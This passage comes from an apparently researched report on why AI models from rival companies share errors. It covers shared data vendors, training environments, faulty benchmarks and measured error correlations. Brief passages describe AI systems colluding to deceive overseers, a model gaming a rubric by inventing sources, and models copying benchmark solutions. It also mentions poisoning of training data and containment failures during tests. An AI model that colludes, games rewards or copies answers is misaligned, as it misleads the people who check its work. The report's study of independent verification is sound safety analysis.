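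((e_A + e_B) / 2)² = (e_A² + e_B² + 2 × e_A × e_B) / 4

The last term is positive when both models err in the same direction and negative when they err in opposite directions. If one model's prediction is 3 too high and the other's is 3 too low, their average is correct. Penalizing the product of the errors therefore trains the models to make errors that cancel.

Written answers don't cancel, so the penalty has to take another form. The developer can train both models to reduce:

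loss of A + loss of B + λ × penalty

Each loss measures one model's errors, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for diversity. The penalty could be the probability of a matching error or of a joint failure, and the two can lead to different results.

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia, and each answers Canberra with probability 60%, Sydney with 30% and Melbourne with 10%. If each answers once, separately, the chance that they give the same wrong answer is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 10%, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Now suppose training swaps the second model's wrong answers, so that it says Sydney 10% of the time and Melbourne 30%. The chance of the same wrong answer falls to 6%, but the chance that both are wrong is still 16%. The change helps a user who compares the answers, but not a system that needs at least one right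 answer.

The penalty requires questions with known answers. Without them, the developer could only penalise agreement in general, which would push one model away from the correct answer whenever the other gave it. If the answer key contains an error, both models will learn it. The penalty also applies only to the training questions, so the models may still share errors on questions they have never seen.

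Training the models together also means they can't be developed separately. That would be awkward for competing companies, because at least one would need the other's outputs during training.

A different approach is to give the models opposing jobs. Drexler proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) for AI systems that may be much more capable than people. In the version reprinted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, some systems propose answers or plans and others compete to find flaws in them. The systems should have different histories, knowledge and objectives, and limited ways to communicate with each other.

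Drexler is concerned about collusion, in which systems cooperate to deceive people. Diversity helps because deception may fail if even one critic exposes it, and critics with adversarial objectives have a reason to do so. This argument doesn't directly apply to honest mistakes. A critic with every incentive to find a flaw will still miss it if it shares the false belief of the system that proposed the answer. Giving the critic different knowledge could help.

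### Checkers that are not learned models

The most thorough way to separate a checker from the model it checks is to use a tool that learned nothing from training data. For software, Ghanem recommends using such tools wherever they exist. They include static analysers, which examine code without running it; fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to make it crash; and proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. A tool that detects invalid memory access, for example, doesn't depend on what a language model has learned about how code normally looks.

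Ghanem identifies limited coverage as the weakness of these tools. An analyser finds the kinds of fault it was designed to find. It can't tell that a program wrongly gives junior staff access to payroll records unless someone has written down who should have access.

Independence is not enough without coverage. A tool that misses every fault of a certain kind still meets the definition of failure independence from the model for those faults. Its miss rate on them is 100% regardless of the task's difficulty, so its covariance with the model's errors is zero.

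Even when a tool applies, someone must decide what it should check. Ghanem cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that it meets its specification. The proof depends on that specification and on assumptions about the compiler and hardware. If a language model writes both a program and its specification, a proof that they match can't reveal a misreading that appears in both.

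Such tools can check less in reports and advice. A simple program can recalculate a total or confirm that a cited document exists, but it can't judge whether a summary is fair.

### What a different vendor covers

Ghanem lists six dimensions along which two AI roles, such as a code writer and a code reviewer, may share an origin. The last column applies Ghanem's comments on what buying from a different vendor achieves.

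| Dimension | What the two roles may share | Does a different vendor separate it? |
|---|---|---|
| D1: data provenance | Training texts, public code, documentation | Usually not |
| D2: model lineage | Starting weights, a model whose outputs both learned from, or an architecture family | Partly |
| D3: training and alignment procedure, vendor | Data for reinforcement and safety training, evaluation tests | Yes |
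| D4: toolchain and context | Instructions, retrieved documents, surrounding software | No |
| D5: verification method | Reliance on a learned model, a fixed tool or a formal proof | No |
| D6: epistemic basis of the oracle | The standard for the check: a model's own expectation, a written specification or the user's actual need | No |

Using a different vendor therefore covers D3 and part of D2. Even the "yes" for D3 is generous, because Ghanem also notes that vendors evaluate their models on common test suites. Ghanem hypothesizes that measured overlap on the first three dimensions predicts joint failures much better than vendor names do, but reports no experiment to test this.

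A buyer can control some of the other dimensions directly. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a panel of Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, which its designers chose to make the training as independent as possible. They count three vendors, three continents and three training collections (although Anthropic and Meta are both American). All three models read the same retrieved documents before answering, which is a shared D4 on Ghanem's list. The designers found that independent training did not make the models' errors independent. The operator of such a panel could give each model documents from a different search system without any vendor changing its training.

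## What do models from rival companies still share?

Models from rival companies have separate owners and separate weights, but the companies collect much of the same web text, buy training data from the same suppliers and compare their models on the same tests. Each of these could be a *common cause*, a single factor that makes several systems fail together.

To show that something is a common cause, you need evidence that the companies share it and that sharing it gives their models the same error. Journalists and the companies themselves have supplied a good deal of evidence about what the companies share. There is much less evidence that sharing it leads to the same errors, because outsiders can rarely trace an error from its source to a finished model.

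| Possible common cause | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendors | Several rivals have bought from the same firms | The purchases taught their models the same mistakes |
| Web text and training methods | Rivals' models share some wrong answers | The shared text or methods cause them |
| Benchmarks | Widely used tests contain many faulty items | Tuning to those tests gives models the same faults |
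| Testing contractors | Several rivals used one firm | Its oversights let the same flaws through |

### Annotation and expert-data vendors

After pre-training, developers need examples of good answers and judgements about which answers are better. They buy many of these from firms that recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have paid such firms billions of dollars.

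For years, Scale AI was one of the main suppliers. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, names Google, Meta and OpenAI as customers, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) adds Microsoft and xAI. Google was the largest customer and, according to Reuters' sources, spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue. It had planned to spend $200 million in 2025, the sources said.

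In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's customers, who often gave its workers proprietary data and prototype products, worried that a rival would now learn their plans. Reuters reported that Google had decided to leave and that Microsoft and xAI were also backing away. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Metz that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, but said the process had begun before the Meta deal and Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* reports that Scale laid off 200 people from its data-labelling business in July.

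Some of the departing customers ended up sharing suppliers. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Metz's unnamed source said that OpenAI was relying more on newer firms such as Mercor. A year later, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models.

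Meta also bought from Scale's competitors, even after investing in Scale. It was a customer of one of them, Mercor, until spring 2026, when it paused the work indefinitely after a security breach, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, which cites WIRED. Attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a free tool that millions of developers use to connect their software to AI services, so the breach was another example of many companies depending on one component. Meta had not resumed the work by July. OpenAI, Google and Meta had therefore all bought from Scale and later from Mercor.

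The overlap extends to Chinese developers, who buy from Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*. It names Alibaba as a Mercor customer, based on data its writers obtained, and cites reports that Surge has sold to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a Forbes article, Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but says they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers' total spending with American vendors at roughly half a billion dollars. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cautions that this figure covers data services in general, and that nobody has given a separate estimate for the training environments that have caused most concern.

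### How a vendor could pass one mistake to two models

When two companies use the same data vendor, a mistake could reach both models through shared workers, shared instructions or a finished product sold to both. But the companies don't necessarily receive the same data. The vendor may assign different people to each client, and a client may commission work that nobody else gets.

If a doctor with an outdated belief about a drug writes example answers for two AI companies, that belief enters both training sets. One contractor's odd opinion probably has little effect among thousands of others, but an error common in a profession could have a large effect. Using separate vendors wouldn't remove such an error, since both would recruit from the same profession.

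Instructions to graders can do more damage, because they affect every judgement the graders make. If a vendor teaches its graders to prefer answers that sound confident, each model trained on their judgements will tend to sound more confident, even when it is wrong.

The most direct way for rival models to pick up the same habit is through a shared *reinforcement learning environment*, a simulated setting in which a model practises a task and receives a score. ChinaTalk gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint that a vendor supplies with a grading rubric. Suppose the rubric awards a point for every slide that cites a source, but nobody checks whether the source exists. A model can then raise its score by inventing sources. If two companies buy this environment, both their models may learn to invent sources, and either may be a poor judge of invented sources in the other's slides.

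Vendors have good reason to sell the same environment more than once, because a second sale costs them almost nothing and an environment loses value as models improve. ChinaTalk relays reports that Chinese developers have bought exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. American developers may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product, but the vendor can still apply what it learned to its next job. Surge's website advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

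A product that a rival has already used should have fewer errors, since the first buyer will have complained about the obvious ones. But the first buyer overlooked the errors that remain, and the second buyer may well overlook them too. Testing had the same effect on the programs in the KFK experiment.

All of this describes how a shared error could arise, but no one seems to have publicly traced the same error in two companies' models to one vendor's work.

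### Web text and training methods

The evidence is somewhat better for shared training text, because researchers can look for the errors it would be expected to produce. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* tested four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions. They credited a script with a feature it lacks about four times as often as they missed a feature it has, and 44% of the shared errors were about whether people used a script for religion.

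This pattern would make sense if web pages tend to associate unfamiliar scripts with religion, but the paper doesn't examine any training data. Some of the 172 could also be mistakes in the answer key. The key comes from a database whose coders agreed well but not perfectly. If an entry is wrong, four models that answer correctly will appear to share an error.

Public code may have a similar effect. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem attributes such errors to insecure code in the training data. That is plausible, but some of the overlap may arise, as Eckhardt and Lee would explain it, because C makes certain mistakes easy for anyone.

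Shared text also lets attackers target several companies' models at once. Ghanem cites research showing that people can plant harmful material in web-scale training datasets at modest cost. A false claim on a page that several companies collect could reach all of their models, and checking one model against another would then appear to confirm it.

The companies also train their models in similar ways. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Most developers also use both of the main kinds of reward in post-training, and each could produce shared errors:

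- *Preference training* rewards answers that people like. If raters at every company prefer a fluent answer to an honest "I don't know", models from all of those companies will learn to answer when they should decline.
- *Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* improves the skills that a program can score. Companies that rely on it may all neglect the same hard-to-score skills, such as noticing that a question rests on a false assumption. A reward for the final answer alone also lets a model succeed with bad reasoning.

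In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found strongly correlated errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and shared architecture as possible causes, but says the study can't separate them.

In one of Spiro's comparisons, the models' errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the errors that human forecasters had made before ChatGPT existed. This is some evidence that the models absorbed human biases from their training data. But five topics are very few, and Spiro measures both sets of errors against the real outcomes of many of the same questions. If a topic happened to produce surprising outcomes, people and models would both appear biased in the same direction, even if the models had learned nothing from people.

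People also take their methods with them when they change jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Wang went to Meta from a company whose staff had handled prototypes from Meta's rivals. These moves are not evidence that any particular mistake spread between the companies. Some developers also train their models on a rival model's outputs, which can pass on that model's mistakes directly.

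### Benchmarks

Developers use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model as well as to advertise the finished one, and many companies use the same benchmarks. They therefore tend to improve the skills that those benchmarks measure and leave the same gaps elsewhere. In terms of the difficulty function, inputs that no benchmark covers stay hard for all of their models.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can lead rival companies to release models that make the same mistakes. Suppose that the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and a company is choosing between two versions of its model that do equally well on the other 950. One version answers the 50 questions correctly, and the other gives the key's wrong answers. The second version scores five percentage points higher, so the company releases it. A rival with a similar choice does the same. Both released models now give the same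 50 wrong answers, even though neither company trained on the benchmark. Real versions would differ on fewer of the faulty questions, but choosing by score would still favor the version that matches more of the key's errors.

In 2026, audits found many faults of this kind in two widely used programming benchmarks, where automatic tests serve as the answer key.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real Python projects. A model has to fix a bug or add a feature, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. At least 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 tasks, is therefore faulty. Over the preceding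 six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so a lead of a few points could depend on how a model handles faulty tasks. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI recommended **SWE-bench Pro** as the successor to the older benchmark. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes developers moving to it. Scale AI, which had sold training data to several developers, wrote and released this test for comparing their models. OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks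 were too strict, some too vague and some misleading.

A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some of the tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose, so a model can pass only if it guesses or remembers those names. Two models that both pass such a test may have memorised the same project, so their agreement is not evidence that either can program well. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

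These audits document faults in the tests. They don't show that any two models learned the same bad behaviour from those faults, although the cases of models copying from edit histories come close to showing it.

Faulty answer keys can also distort benchmark measurements of whether models fail together. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of 950 items with correct answer keys, and their failures are independent. On another 50 items, both models are right but a faulty key marks them wrong. The results then show 145 errors for each model and about 60 joint failures. The measured error correlation is φ = 0.31, even though the models' real errors are unrelated. The measured correlation may instead be too low if both models give the same wrong answer as the key, because the results count their shared error as two successes. Researchers therefore have to check the answer key before measuring error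 correlation, particularly on items that every model seems to get wrong.

### Testing contractors

Developers also hire outside firms to test their models' security and look for dangerous abilities. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that security incidents at all three companies involved the same contractor, Irregular.

These incidents suggest that several developers can be exposed to problems at one contractor. The incidents were failures to contain models during tests, so they are not evidence that the companies' models give the same wrong answers. A gap in the contractor's tests would be less visible. If the tests missed some type of flaw, each customer could release a model with that flaw, believing that an outsider had checked for it. A buyer comparing two of these models might count two separate safety evaluations, although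 both missed the same type of flaw.

### What contracts and secrecy hide

Much of what the public knows about data vendors comes from unnamed sources and leaked documents. These can show that a company paid a vendor, but usually not what it bought or which model the data went into. To judge whether two models were trained on the same mistake, an outsider would need to know whether both developers bought the same training environment, whether either paid for exclusive use, and what instructions the graders followed.

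The people who do the work could answer some of this, but their contracts often forbid it. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor described her work for a leading AI company but withheld her real name because of confidentiality clauses.

A developer may also find it hard to list its own data purchases. The Information reports that Anthropic has tried many data start-ups, and that individual teams or researchers at AI companies often make their own contracts. At OpenAI, a central team manages the suppliers, so it could presumably produce a list more easily.

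Even complete vendor lists from two developers might not reveal a shared source, because vendors have their own suppliers. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reports that Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on companies' internal documents and messages and resell them to developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Micro1 and Mercor both made offers for the recruitment company VanHack's data, and VanHack chose Micro1. If another company accepted two such offers, the same documents could reach two developers through vendors that appear unrelated.

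Unless a law requires more disclosure, developers don't know what their rivals bought. A vendor that supplies two rivals could compare their purchases, but customers pay it partly to keep their orders secret.

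## How correlated are the errors of current models?

Outsiders usually can't find out what two rival developers' training data have in common, but they can give both developers' models the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with several hundred language models, measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer, how often they fail on the same items, and how often every model in a large group fails at once. The models shared more errors than independent models would. How many more is less certain, because the figures depend on what each study counted as an error.

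### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to every question. HuggingFace's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

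When two models both got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% of the time on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, and 33% on Helm, where they have four. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, though an undisclosed common origin would explain the match.

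They then ran a regression to see which pairs matched most:

- *Same developer*: this added 6.6 percentage points to the matching rate on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm.
- *Same base architecture*: this added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Helm includes many proprietary models whose architecture isn't public.
- *Accuracy*: if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 5 points on HuggingFace and 13.5 on Helm.

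On Helm, then, two strong models from different companies would typically match more often than two average models from the same company. These associations may not be causal, because the researchers didn't control how the models were built. Experiments that vary one factor at a time are a better guide to causes. The regression also left about two-thirds of the variation on HuggingFace unexplained.

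A matching rate doesn't measure how often two models fail together. If two models miss the same five questions out of 1,000 and give the same wrong answer on three of them, their matching rate is 60%. The rate is also 60% if they miss the same 300 questions and give the same wrong answer on 180.

The comparison with chance also underestimates how often independent models would give the same wrong answer, because it assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting. Exam writers try to include a tempting one. Suppose two unrelated models, when they fail, each choose the most tempting wrong option 70% of the time and the other two options 20% and 10% of the time. They will match on 54% of their joint failures, not far below the 60% on Helm. This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard inputs, applied to wrong answers. A user who compares the two models' answers will miss the error whatever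 causes the match, but different training may not help much if the cause is the question itself.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and correlated errors. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong, so they appear to share an error. More accurate models make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

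Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by many employers that rely on language models. Each employer ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues designed a measure of similarity, called CAPA or κₚ, that allows for this:

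κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all questions. The chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that have the same average probabilities of being right as the real ones and spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

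Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always give a single definite answer. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 = 65.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κₚ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

Unlike φ, κₚ treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Unlike Kim and colleagues' matching rate, it also rises when the two models fail on the same questions more often. Because κₚ combines these two effects, you can't work out the joint failure rate from it alone.

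Goel and colleagues found that κₚ rises as models become more capable. Their analysis covered more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*. The finding agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy, but both studies assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If stronger models fail mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong option, their measured similarity will rise even if their training has not become more alike.

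The similarity affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, even after adjusting for accuracy (remaining correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

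### Failing on the same items

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ directly. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The φ between two models averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

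#### The effective number of models

Kohli converts this correlation into an *effective number of models*, which is how many independent models would carry as much information as the correlated group. The formula comes from survey statistics. Score each of k models 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and take the average score on each item. If each model's score has variance v and every pair has correlation φ, then:

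variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For n independent models, the variance of the average is v / n. Setting the two equal gives:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's panel of nine models has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would bring this number closer to 1/φ, about 2.6 here, but never past it. Five models already provide 1.95 effective votes, so the last four add only 0.23.

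The number describes how much the average vote varies, so you can't find how often all the models are wrong by multiplying that many error rates together. Kohli's models were each wrong on about 32% of items, so two independent models would both be wrong on about 11%. All nine were wrong on 5.1%. That is still far more than if the nine were independent, when they would all be wrong on less than one item in 10,000.

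In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 items. On 29 of these they all chose the same wrong label, so comparing their answers would have caught only the other 22 failures. If the models had picked at random between the two wrong labels, all nine would have matched on about one such item in 256.

#### Are these really errors?

People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, because Kohli deliberately drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement. If 55 annotators say that the second sentence follows from the first and 45 say it doesn't, a model that agrees with the 45 counts as wrong. If nine models give that answer, it counts as a joint failure, even though the answer is reasonable.

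Two of Kohli's checks suggest that this is not the main explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Kohli also tested the nine models on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses and the benchmark specifies the correct choice, and found an average φ of 0.44, higher than on the disputed sentences.

Kohli also argues that shared difficulty explains little of the correlation. Shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement reduced φ to 0.06. But this test measures difficulty by human disagreement, and a sentence that people find easy may be hard for every model. The test therefore can't rule out the mechanism that Eckhardt and Lee described.

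#### The comparison with people

Kohli estimates that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the study's three sets of sentence pairs, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people in two ways.

First, Kohli's estimate draws ten labels at random from each item's pool of a hundred instead of following individual annotators from item to item, so it removes any habits that particular annotators share. Second, the human majority defines the correct answer. If 80 annotators misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as correct, whereas nine models that share a mistake all count as wrong. People may still be more independent than models, but this estimate can't show by how much.

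### Does a different family help?

In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same family had a φ about 0.05 higher than pairs from different families. This difference rests on only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because the panel was smaller and partly because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

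*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between same-family and cross-family pairs. It used 21 judges to check claims about 12,726 products, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The average φ was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But the 21 judges were seven models with three prompts each, so the within-family figure compares the same model under different prompts.

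A useful reference point is 0.53, a model's correlation with itself after its instructions were reworded. Switching to another company's model lowered the correlation by only a further 0.19. The 21 judges had an average φ of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

The reference labels probably hide some of the models' shared errors. Scarinci and colleagues started with machine-generated labels and sent a label to an expert only when most of the panel disagreed with it. They accepted the other 89% without review. If the generator and most of the judges made the same mistake, the wrong label was treated as correct. An expert later checked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12, so the effect is small, but the missed errors are the shared ones that a study of joint failure needs to count.

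The same problem affects the panel's accuracy, which was about 95%, three percentage points above that of its best single judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge on most tasks. Some of the difference may come from labels that the first panel helped choose.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the largest study of models released in 2026. Its first pool had 15 models, with different models from one company counted as a family. On a mix of mostly easy questions, φ was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. The gap is small, as it was in Kohli's panel.

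*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations (φ) between their errors of 0.38 to 0.65. Most of its authors work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the correct answers, and the marking was strict. One question asked for the balance on a deposit of $50,000 after 18 months. The expected answer was $53,892.27, and three models gave $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45. All three were marked wrong, which raises φ, even though anyone comparing their answers would have seen that they disagreed.

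The averages from these studies are surprisingly close. The last column applies the formula above to each of them:

| Study | Task | Models or judges | Average φ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs, main set | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs, second source | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Kohli | Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Kohli | Choosing the better response | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
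| Scarinci and colleagues | Product descriptions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Chen | Mostly easy questions | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 |

φ depends on how difficulty varies within the test, how much the models' accuracies differ, and errors in the answer key, so 0.4 is not a fixed value. Different combinations of these factors could produce similar averages. The table makes it unlikely that the correlation comes from one unusual dataset. No panel in the table, however large, was worth more than three independent models by this measure.

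### Why forecasting errors look so similar

Spiro's forecasting study has a much higher correlation, 0.77, but it uses a different definition of error. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had already been resolved, and Spiro scored the outcome as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

error of A = forecast of A − outcome

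error of B = forecast of B − outcome

When two forecasters answer the same question, each one's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. If the answer is yes, every forecast below 1 has a negative error, and if it is no, every forecast above 0 has a positive error. The errors of any two forecasters therefore tend to move together, even if their forecasts have nothing in common.

This effect can produce a high correlation even when two people know nothing and separately pick random numbers between 0 and 1 as their forecasts. If half the questions resolve yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Each forecast has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75, almost the same as Spiro's figure.

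The three models may still share many real errors, but a correlation of 0.77 can't show that they do. A simple improvement would be to compare the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. The outcome is constant within each group, so differences in outcome can't create a correlation there.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The comparison is fair only if the human errors include a yes-or-no outcome in the same way. Spiro also estimates that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters (the formula above gives 1.2), but this estimate has the same problem as the correlation.

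Another of Spiro's results is better evidence of a shared tendency. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Average errors like these don't affect a correlation, so the arithmetic above doesn't explain them.

### When every model is wrong

A company with many models available might hope that at least one of them will be right. Correlations between pairs can't tell it how often this hope will fail. Consider three models and four equally common questions:

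| | Case 1: models that fail | Case 2: models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C | None |
| Question 2 | A only | A and B |
| Question 3 | B only | A and C |
| Question 4 | C only | B and C |

In both cases, each model fails on half the questions and both models in each pair fail together on a quarter, so φ is 0 for every pair. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

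Chen proves the general result and then directly measures the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The larger pool had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and many small open models. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Therefore, no system that picks one of their answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to a chosen model, could score above 94.8% on these problems.

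Chen also calculated how often all the models would fail together if one common difficulty factor explained their pairwise correlations. The prediction was 2.1%, and the models actually failed together about two and a half times as often. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used ordinary φ values in this calculation, which lowered the prediction to 0.16% and made the excess look more than ten times larger than it is.

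Because there were only 17 failures, the true rate is uncertain, and Chen gives a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The rate is also sensitive to errors in the answer key, and would fall to 3.6% if five of the 17 problems had faulty keys. Automatic marking can introduce errors too. Chen's first marking program underrated models that gave long answers, in one case by 26 percentage points, and Chen had to mark everything again.

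The format of the question also affects how often models fail together. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because in a large group some model is likely to guess the right option. When people use these models to write reports, there are no options to guess from.

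### Combining the measures

A user who trusts two models when they agree wants to know how often their agreement is wrong. This depends on both models' error rates, on φ, and on how often they match when both fail. Suppose each model answers 20% of a set of four-option questions wrongly. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is then:

| | Random choice among wrong options (33% match) | Helm average (60% match) |
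|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (φ = 0) | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Correlated failures (φ = 0.4) | 4.7% | 8.1% |

The two kinds of overlap make each other worse. With values close to those researchers have measured, the answer that models agree on is wrong about four times as often as it would be if the models were independent and chose their wrong answers at random. The 8.1% is only an illustration, because the matching rate and φ come from different models and questions.

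## Which differences in training reduce shared errors?

Kim and colleagues compared existing models that differed in many ways, so their regression can't show which difference matters. To find out, researchers have to change one thing, retrain the model and count the shared errors again. They have done this with image-recognition networks, many of which take little compute to train. For language models, they have mostly compared finished models that differ in data, architecture and objective all at once.

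The table ranks the changes roughly by their effect on image networks, followed by three that researchers have tried mainly on language models.

| Change | Image networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A different view of each input | Lowest correlation, but weaker networks | Rewording the question raised accuracy in one study |
| Data from a different source, often with a different objective | Largest effect of any training change | No known test |
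| Different objective, same data | Next largest, but only two models | No known test |
| Random halves of one dataset | Lower correlation, but no fewer joint failures | No known test |
| A penalty for shared errors | Small gain at first, then a loss | Tested only inside a single model |
| Different architecture | Little or moderate effect | No separate test |
| Different random starting weights | Least effect | No known test |
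| A different model, with everything changed at once | – | Clear but partial gain |
| Different programming language | – | Small gain |
| Different style of prompt | – | Almost no gain |

### Separate data for small networks

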